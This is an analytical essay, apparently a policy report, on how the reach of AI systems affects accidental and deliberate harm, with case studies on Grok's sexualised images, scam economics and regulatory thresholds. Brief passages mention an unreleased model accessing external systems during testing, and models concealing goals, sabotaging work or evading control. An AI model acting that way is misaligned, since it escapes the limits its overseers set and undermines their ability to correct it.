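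Before the shared model, there were ten failures a day, and staff who could correct 20 a day corrected practically all of them. The shared model averages only two failures a day, but they come in batches too large for staff to handle, so staff correct an average of 0.4 a day and 1.6 get through. The shared model still does less harm overall unless a failure that gets through does more than about six times as much harm as one that staff correct. A wrong drug dose could easily be that much worse if it isn't corrected, though a wrong delivery date probably wouldn't be.

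Central control also makes repairs faster. OpenAI removed much of the flattery from ChatGPT with one change on a Sunday night, and in October 2025 it used the same kind of central update to improve answers to users in distress. If 1,000 organisations each ran their own model, each would have to find and fix the problem itself, and some never would. More people might also notice and report a fault in a widely used model. This advantage is smaller for faults that users like or can't see, and every central repair carries its own risk, as the configuration update of 25 July showed.

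A company can keep many of the benefits of a shared model and still arrange a second provider for emergencies. This backup should help more with outages than with wrong answers, since Kim and colleagues found that good models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. It won't help with outages either if both providers rent their computers from the same data centre.

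## How does wide availability change deliberate misuse?

The previous section described faults that harmed people accidentally. Some people also use AI to cause harm on purpose, and in those cases the danger comes from the model working well. Wide availability lets more people attempt this, and attempt it more often. The resulting harm is harder to predict, because most attempts fail and potential victims can use AI to protect themselves.

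### People, attempts, success and harm

A product of four terms gives the total:

expected harm from misuse = people who try × attempts per person × success rate × harm per success

An attempt succeeds if it does what the person wanted, for instance if a stranger sends money or a fake photograph appears online. A tool can become more available in several ways, which act mainly on different terms:

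| Change in the tool | Term it mainly affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access | People who try | Anyone with an account can make the request |
| Lower price | Attempts per person | A scammer writes to 100,000 strangers instead of 500 |
| Easier use | People who try, success rate | Nobody has to learn photo-editing software |
| Built-in distribution | Harm per success | The picture appears where the victim's friends will see it |

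A tool that is easy to use attracts people who want to misuse it but have little skill or patience, so the average success rate may fall even as the number of successes rises. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and ban accounts, but it can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. As with accidents, the added harm is only the harm beyond what the same people would have done with older tools.

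Better image models can make any trick that depends on a convincing picture more likely to work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2026 finding that American adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, they did so 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

### Why a worse scam can claim more victims

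Suppose a scammer has $1,000 a month to spend. Paying people to write personal messages costs $2 per message, and 2% of recipients send money, so the scammer can send 500 messages and defraud 10 people. An automated system costs one cent per message but is much less convincing, so only 0.1% of recipients send money. With the same $1,000, the scammer can now send 100,000 messages and defraud 100 people, ten times as many as before, even though each message is a twentieth as likely to work.

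The cost per message also determines which scams are profitable. If each victim loses $300, a scam that spends $2 per message makes a profit only if more than one recipient in 150 pays. At one cent per message, that threshold falls to one in 30,000. Crude scams that used to lose money become profitable, and people who couldn't afford to run a scam before now can. The same arithmetic can help defenders, because anything that raised the cost from one cent to ten would cut the number of victims a scammer could reach on the same budget from 100 to 10.

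The example assumes that the scammer needs no extra labour once somebody replies. Romance scams used to need a lot, because someone had to keep up weeks of affectionate conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual ChatGPT prompting and an automated chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, the operators were based in Cambodia and used the automation to sustain the conversations. If that works, AI removes the labour of continuing the conversation as well as the cost of the first message.

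### Grok's images on X

The clearest case of mass misuse so far involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users can ask Grok questions in public through its account on X. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes a feature, added in late 2025, that let them alter photographs of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". On 31 December Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest in the feature surged.

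In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

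The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder reports that 12,995 images, or 65%, met this definition, which scales up to about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

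A sample of 20,000 makes the 65% precise. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 cases. Chance alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes in judging age. The larger uncertainty is what the three million images represent, because the definition includes ordinary swimwear and AFP reported that the group did not say how many images people had made without the subject's consent. Musk's picture of himself, for example, would have counted. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. The three shares differ partly because the researchers counted different things, but all three imply millions of images or close to it.

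Cheap, easy-to-use tools for making such pictures already existed. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a "nudifier", software that makes people in photographs appear naked, which requires only an email address and provides the first few images free. Price and ease of use therefore explain little of what happened on X. The difference was that millions of people already had X open, saw others making the requests, and could copy them in a few words. Many of them would probably never have looked for a nudifier. Grok then published the result on X, where the woman in the picture and the people who knew her could find it.

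Conger and colleagues compare this with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the average rate implied by the Center's estimate, Grok produced 43,000 sexualised images in about four hours. Fake pornographic videos are usually more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini, so the comparison is a better guide to the number of attempts than to the total harm.

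Integration was one of several causes. The feature was also new, Musk had publicised it, and Grok refused few requests. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A model with stricter safeguards could have been just as integrated into X and produced far fewer of these images.

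### What X and the regulators did

X at first treated the problem as one of individual users. According to TechSpot, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The model's capabilities had not changed, so the drop is good evidence that the number of images depended on access and price.

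The following week, X said it would stop Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for pictures of people in bikinis but still produced ones of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform. Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

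Several countries banned Grok within weeks, but formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened one on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X. In October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It has made no finding yet. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

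The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The central issue is whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform and sent the Commission a report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that one of X's three annual risk reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and that none of them mentioned Grok, so X had in effect assessed the network without the chatbot. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

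In the United States, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November under consumer protection law over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). Elon Musk's SpaceX has owned xAI, the company that develops Grok, since February. The lawsuits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (AP, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

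On 2 December 2026 the European Union also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The same day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The request is an attempt to reduce access, since most people find these tools through app stores and search engines.

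Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including about one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For another 22, pages showed a link to a nudifier beside their portrait or biography, so visitors could make such images themselves. Action against large platforms will not be enough, because most of this material is on small sites, often offshore, to which the strictest European duties do not apply.

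### How capabilities spread

Grok spread an ability that many tools already had. For more dangerous abilities, it matters who gets them first and how soon others follow. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. More people can reach a given capability (the access effect), and those who spend the most can reach capabilities nobody had before (the performance effect).

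Suppose each dollar spent on training a model buys ten times as much as it used to. A model that once cost $100 million then costs $10 million, so many more organisations can afford one (the access effect). A company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion (the performance effect). The leading developers stay ahead, even as others gain the abilities the leaders had earlier. In the misuse formula, the access effect mostly adds people and attempts, whereas the performance effect can raise the success rate or make a worse kind of harm possible. New dangers should therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers, and the time available to prepare lasts until others catch up.

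The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the gap to the best public closed models was about three months on 3 December. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its own index. The lag may be longer in practice, because *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train for as easily. Running the best open models can require expensive hardware. But models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, which people can run at home without the risk of being banned, trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

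Using a model is getting cheaper too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. The rate for any particular misuse could be very different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

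### When nobody is listening

Cheap access to AI matters less when the hard part of a project is something AI doesn't help with. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) summarises OpenAI's October 2026 report on two influence campaigns. Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention.

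Both groups had the same chatbot, so the difference probably came from what else they did. An official denial shows that a claim reached someone who mattered, though not that many people believed it. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in its February report. According to Digital Watch's summary, the report found that impact depended more on the reach and coordination of accounts than on AI-written content. Borrowing credibility is a recurring tactic. In August, OpenAI banned a pro-Russia network that promoted a think tank with misattributed academic research, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

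ChatGPT helped these operators produce more text, but they had to find an audience themselves, whereas X provided both the tool and the audience. OpenAI's reports may make AI-assisted propaganda look less effective than it is, because the company can describe only the campaigns it catches on its own products. It misses operators who hide well or run an open model on their own machines.

### Attack and defence

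Defenders also get cheaper and better tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side gains when both invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through unknown software flaws, increasing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws. An attacker and a defender search separately, each has the same chance x of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which on average number

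usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − x)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When an attacker and a defender both do little searching for flaws, most of what the attacker finds is new to the defender, but when both search hard, the defender has already repaired nearly every flaw the attacker finds. Similarly, a few extra troops may help an invader slip through gaps in a border's defenses, but a defender with enough troops leaves no gaps.

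The favourable end of the table depends on conditions that may not hold. The number of flaws has to stay fixed, but AI is helping programmers write far more code. The defender has to search as hard as the attacker, which a small clinic with old software won't do. Fixes also have to reach users at once. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and AI shortens the time needed to exploit it.

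Defenders used AI on a large scale in 2026, searching their own software for security flaws with models such as Anthropic's Mythos. One result was November's rush of repairs. Nobody has published a count of the attacks these repairs prevented, so we can't tell whether software as a whole has passed the peak in the table.

### When one success is enough

The total harm from scams and fake images grows with the number of successful attempts, so a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts prevents roughly 90% of the harm. A company can also learn from the early cases, as X did when it restricted Grok after nine days.

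Even a small chance of success matters when a weapon could kill a million people. Suppose ten groups a year try to build one and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. By the same formula as for rare failures, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 100 and their chance to 1 in 1,000, it would be about 9.5%. A safeguard that stopped 90% of these attempts would reduce it to 1% a year, or nearly one in ten over a decade. Most decades would pass without a death, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the safeguard was good enough. Severity also determines whether a single failure of defence is tolerable. The one flaw left in the last row of the table is tolerable if it lets in a thief, but perhaps not if it gives someone control of a power grid.

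The number of users is also a poor guide to this kind of risk. Hardly anyone wants to kill a million people, so most of ChatGPT's billion users add nothing to the first term of the formula. The risk depends on whether the few who do want to gain a skill they lacked, and they could get it from a model with only ten thousand users. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards however few people use a system. These thresholds don't prevent cases like Grok's, because editing a photo to show a stranger in a bikini doesn't require a dangerous level of ability.

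## At what point does a capability become a serious risk?

Suppose an AI system makes a fatal mistake once in ten million uses. If a thousand people each use it once a week, it will probably never kill anyone, but if a billion people do, it will kill about a hundred people a week. For a system that could help someone release a deadly virus, the number of users matters much less. Some rules therefore use capability thresholds, and others use reach thresholds, which depend on how many people use a system.

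### The break-even level of use

Let H be the amount of harm per year that someone judges serious. If p is the share of uses in which a failure gets past every check, and s is the average harm per failure, then N uses a year cause an expected harm of N × p × s. Setting this equal to H and solving for N gives the break-even level of use:

N* = H/(p × s)

If H is 50 deaths a year, close to the number in a Californian law discussed below, and one use in ten million ends in one death, then N* is 50/(0.0000001 × 1), or 500 million uses a year. At that rate, a clinic chain with 400,000 visits a year, like Penda Health in Nairobi, would cause one death every 25 years. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent only one message a week, they would send 500 million messages in about three days.

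N* can fall while the model stays the same. If the people who check its output start to miss twice as many errors, p doubles and N* drops to 250 million.

Ordinary tests can't establish that N* is high. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure show only that N* is at least about 167,000 uses. A developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that N* is at least 500 million.

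Use above N* is a reason to examine a product closely but not necessarily to withdraw it, since it may still cause fewer deaths than whatever people relied on before.

### When one failure is too many

Dividing H by s gives the number of failures per year that would add up to serious harm. For mistakes that kill one person each, that number is 50. For an attack that kills 5,000 people, it is 0.01, or one successful attack per century. A single success would cause 100 times the yearly harm that counts as serious. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, N* would be 100 attempts a year. A small group could make that many attempts with a model that hardly anyone else used.

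User numbers are therefore most informative when serious harm takes many failures and those failures are spread fairly evenly across users, as is mostly true of wrong doses and bad advice. When a single failure can cause serious harm, ability and access matter more.

Integration can turn a fault that kills one person at a time into one that kills many at once. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a drug for one rare combination of illnesses. A doctor who consults the model occasionally might lose one patient. If 1,000 hospitals receive the same faulty update overnight and their software fills in the dose automatically, 60 patients might die before anyone connects the cases. If the update counts as one failure, those 60 deaths alone exceed the yearly level. The model needs no unusual ability to cause this, and a test of dangerous capabilities would not flag it.

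### What developers' capability thresholds cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the safety policies of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these thresholds concern harms that would be unacceptable even if they happened only once.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

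The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company began preparing a new version. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type while it strengthened its safeguards. A threshold based on user numbers would not have helped, because the public had no access to the model.

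OpenAI handles persuasion outside this framework, through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This makes sense if one persuasive conversation can do only limited harm. But a small effect on each of a billion users could add up to a large one, and a framework about severe harm doesn't specify how many users a model must have before the company should reassess the risk.

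Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, lists "capability or usage" thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

Another threshold depends on integration as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A developer could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems used inside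 major AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

The remaining threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. METR's October 2026 estimate for the company is about twice the earlier pace, but METR's plausible range extends well to either side, and the two organisations may use different baselines. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective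 than it would like.

Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but some of the strongest measures now depend on other companies or governments acting too.

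### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, turned this approach into legal duties. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither threshold depends on the number of users.

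A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
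- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes the fatal mistakes in the first example, however many there are. If 1.2 billion users each sent one message a week, and one message in ten million led to a death, about 6,200 people would die each year. Each death would be a separate incident with one victim, and wrong medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct. The definition would probably also exclude the hospital update that killed 60 people at once, because a wrong dose is neither an attack nor an escape from control.

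The wording matters for crime too. If an automated scam took $300 from each of four million people, for a total of $1.2 billion, a court might well treat it as four million thefts rather than one incident. An earlier draft of the bill fits a long-running scam much better. It would have covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The draft also set a higher threshold for victims, at more than 100. Neither version would have added up unrelated errors by the same model.

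There are good reasons for a narrow definition. It helps developers know which disasters to plan for, and investigators can trace a single incident to a cause more easily than they can trace a slight rise in deaths across a population. Other laws, such as the consumer protection law used in the lawsuits over Grok, also apply to smaller harms. But people usually have to know that they were harmed, and by what, before they can sue, and a patient who receives slightly worse advice may never find out.

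SB 53 does require developers to report some smaller events. A developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it to the state within 15 days if even one person is injured as a result. From January 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of these reports. Its technology department must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

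### Thresholds based on reach

Lawmakers in the European Union and China have tied some duties to the number of users. The table compares these with the EU's threshold for the computing power used in training:

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, yearly independent audits and access to data for researchers |
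| China's rules for human-like AI services | Launch, then 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | A safety assessment for the provincial regulator |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The law presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Several criteria, including 10,000 registered business users in the EU and the number of end users | The European Commission may decide that the same duties apply |

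The Digital Services Act threshold equals about a tenth of the EU's population. One argument for setting it so high is that the duties would cost small services far more per user. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of what the duties cost one large platform, one of which is €260 million a year. At that cost, a service with 159 million users would pay about €1.60 per user, while one with 100,000 would pay €2,600. A drawback of a fixed line is that it can treat services differently when they pose almost the same risk. The games platform Roblox qualified with 46.6 million users, according to PPC Land (2026), and would have escaped the extra duties with two million fewer. Another drawback is that the companies count their own users.

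China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must assess safety before launch, after major technical changes, and again when the service reaches either user threshold. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider responds to users in extreme distress.

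A second assessment can detect harms that a trial before launch could not. In Critch and Russell's story about a chatbot that advised people on stress, the harm appeared only once groups of friends were using it. China's low threshold of 100,000 users also makes sense for a product that people may turn to when lonely or unwell. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At the same rate, a companion service would have about 150 such users at China's threshold and 67,500 at the European threshold of 45 million.

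However, the rules exclude work assistants and question-and-answer services, so a general chatbot could fall outside them even if some people treat it as a companion. The highest fine that Latham & Watkins list is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which a large company could easily afford. Two other measures are stronger. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check for a completed assessment before they list an app.

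The EU's AI Act takes both a model's ability and its reach into account. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and companies can check whether a model meets it before the model has any users. But as algorithms improve, a new model below the threshold can match older ones above it. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider other evidence, including benchmark results and reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting businesses comes closer to measuring integration than counting individuals does, since one company may put a model into software that thousands of people depend on. But that company counts as one business user, and so does a company where two employees use the model to edit their emails.

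### How long it took to designate ChatGPT

ChatGPT's search feature is an example of a service that has passed a reach threshold. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold. By the end of that month, the European Commission was examining whether the service was a platform or a search engine, according to Table.Media's *ChatGPT to be named a very large online platform* (2025).

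The numbers were clear, so the delay was mostly about classification. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". A chatbot writes an answer instead of listing links, and often doesn't search the web. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT also resembles a platform, because it stores what users give it, and that OpenAI should have to address the risks of both search engines and platforms.

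On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, calling it a "hybrid service". It was the first chatbot to receive this status. By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million monthly users, about a third more than in October. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

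The compliance date falls more than 14 months after the October report. Penalties could take much longer. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. On the same schedule, a fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

Some of the delay was reasonable, because nobody had applied the definition to a chatbot before, a hasty decision might not have survived a court challenge, and ChatGPT was already subject to the law's general rules for search engines. But ten months was a long time to settle one question about a service so far above the threshold. The same question should take less time for the next chatbot.

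A faster decision would mainly have given earlier access to evidence. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. They could ask, for example, how often ChatGPT responds badly to users in distress, which OpenAI has not published. A faster decision would not have stopped an episode like the flattering update to GPT-4o, which lasted about five days.

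It is uncertain whether they will get that figure. The 159.1 million are users of the search feature, who are only part of ChatGPT's audience in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the ordinary chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not yet decided. If it decides against this, the strictest duties will apply to the search feature but not to ordinary chats, including those in which people talk at length about their despair.

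### Whether harm follows capability

Rules based on ability or computing power assume that more capable systems are more dangerous. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with capability. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects mostly press reports, and identified six ways AI causes harm. She then checked the list against a random sample of 200 incidents. The most common cause in the sample was failure of the AI system, such as an error or biased output, which contributed to 89 incidents.

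Many of her examples involve simple, single-purpose systems. British authorities cancelled thousands of immigrants' visas after a voice recognition program flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers, who were supposed to catch its mistakes, declared more than half of the tests invalid. In Arkansas, a program that set home care hours for disabled people miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them.

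Software can also do harm while working as intended. Starbucks used a scheduling program to match staff to expected customers, which left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system doubled how often police went to suspected shootings, to about 70 times a day, and officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls.

These cases show that a system can do serious harm without advanced abilities. Showing that capability and harm are only weakly correlated would require measuring both for each system. Hoffmann does not calculate this correlation, and she notes that outsiders often can't tell which model was involved. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, she could not determine whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

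Incident counts also have to be divided by the number of decisions to show how risky each kind of system is. Suppose simple systems make 900 million decisions a year and cause 90 reported incidents, while advanced models make 10 million and cause 10. Nine in ten incidents then involve simple systems, but a decision by an advanced model is ten times as likely to cause one. The database doesn't record how many decisions either kind of system makes. As Hoffmann acknowledges, it also overrepresents events that attract journalists and leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as the effects of relying on AI at school. It therefore misses many of the same harms that SB 53 does.

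Past incidents are an even weaker guide to new dangerous abilities. A database of events up to 2025 could not include a disaster that required a model from 2026. Developers also put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so a dangerous ability may have caused few incidents because the safeguards worked.

Hoffmann's practical advice is better supported than the claim about correlation. In the invented example, regulators who looked only at advanced models would miss 90 of the 100 incidents, even though those models were riskier per use. Her cases are a good argument for checking how organisations use simple systems, but they give little reason to drop thresholds for the most capable ones.

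### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will have time to respond because powerful technology spreads slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course and to spread most slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

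They also think that much of the effort to control risk should happen where AI is deployed. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, but an email provider can see that someone has sent it to a million strangers. Similarly, a hospital knows far more than a developer about which errors would hurt its patients. On this view, organisations can learn from small failures and add protections before they extend AI to more important work.

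The slow start of the AI tool at Penda and the modest rise in finished software on GitHub support them. And in autumn 2026, OpenAI's products for delegating work still had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

Critics point out that AI has spread unusually fast by other measures. ChatGPT reached a billion users in less than four years, and most of them did not need approval from an employer or regulator. While the Commission was deciding how to classify ChatGPT search, the service added almost 39 million monthly users in the EU. Both sides can be right about their own measure, since a person can start asking a chatbot for medical advice in minutes, while a hospital needs years to rebuild its procedures around one. For harms that come from individual conversations, the relevant measure is how fast people start using chatbots.

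Slow adoption also gives less protection once a product is in place. An organisation might spend three years connecting a model to its records, but the developer can replace that model within days, as OpenAI did with the update that made its model's answers more flattering. Organisations may also hand more decisions to a model they already have, as in Anthropic's idea of a deployment overhang.

Use inside AI companies also poses a problem for the argument, because a developer can give a new model access to its own code and research before anyone outside has heard of it. Anthropic's threshold for systems with extensive access reflects this concern. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice still partly applies, since a company that uses its own model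 is also deploying it and can restrict its access. But the company would be checking itself, and slow adoption in hospitals and schools would not delay internal use.

The disagreement is sharpest over harms that need only a few users. A group trying to build a biological weapon does not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions on models are a fragile defence, because others will eventually build similar models without them. They think it is better to strengthen other defences, such as by fixing software flaws or preparing for pandemics. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by only about three months on public benchmarks, which supports the argument that restrictions are fragile but also leaves less time to strengthen other defences. Three months may be long enough to fix flaws in a web browser, but governments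 would struggle to prepare for a new kind of pandemic in that time.

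## How can risk be measured and reduced as use grows?

Slow adoption protects people only if somebody uses the extra time to measure how often a system fails and to fix it. A developer can do this by releasing the system to a small group first and giving more people access only after it passes a test. Makers of self-driving cars have the best measurements so far, because they can count both crashes and miles. For chatbots and agents, the developer usually holds the equivalent records, and outsiders see only some of the failures.

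### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release works as a statistical test if the developer decides beforehand on the highest acceptable failure rate, the number of uses in each stage, and the number of failures that will stop the release.

Suppose a company's 5,000 employees each start 50 sessions a week with a new agent. After four weeks they have completed a million sessions, and the agent has never deleted a file it should have kept. By the rule of three, the rate of such deletions could still be as high as 3 per million sessions. At that rate, there would be about 3,000 deletions in a billion sessions after a public release.

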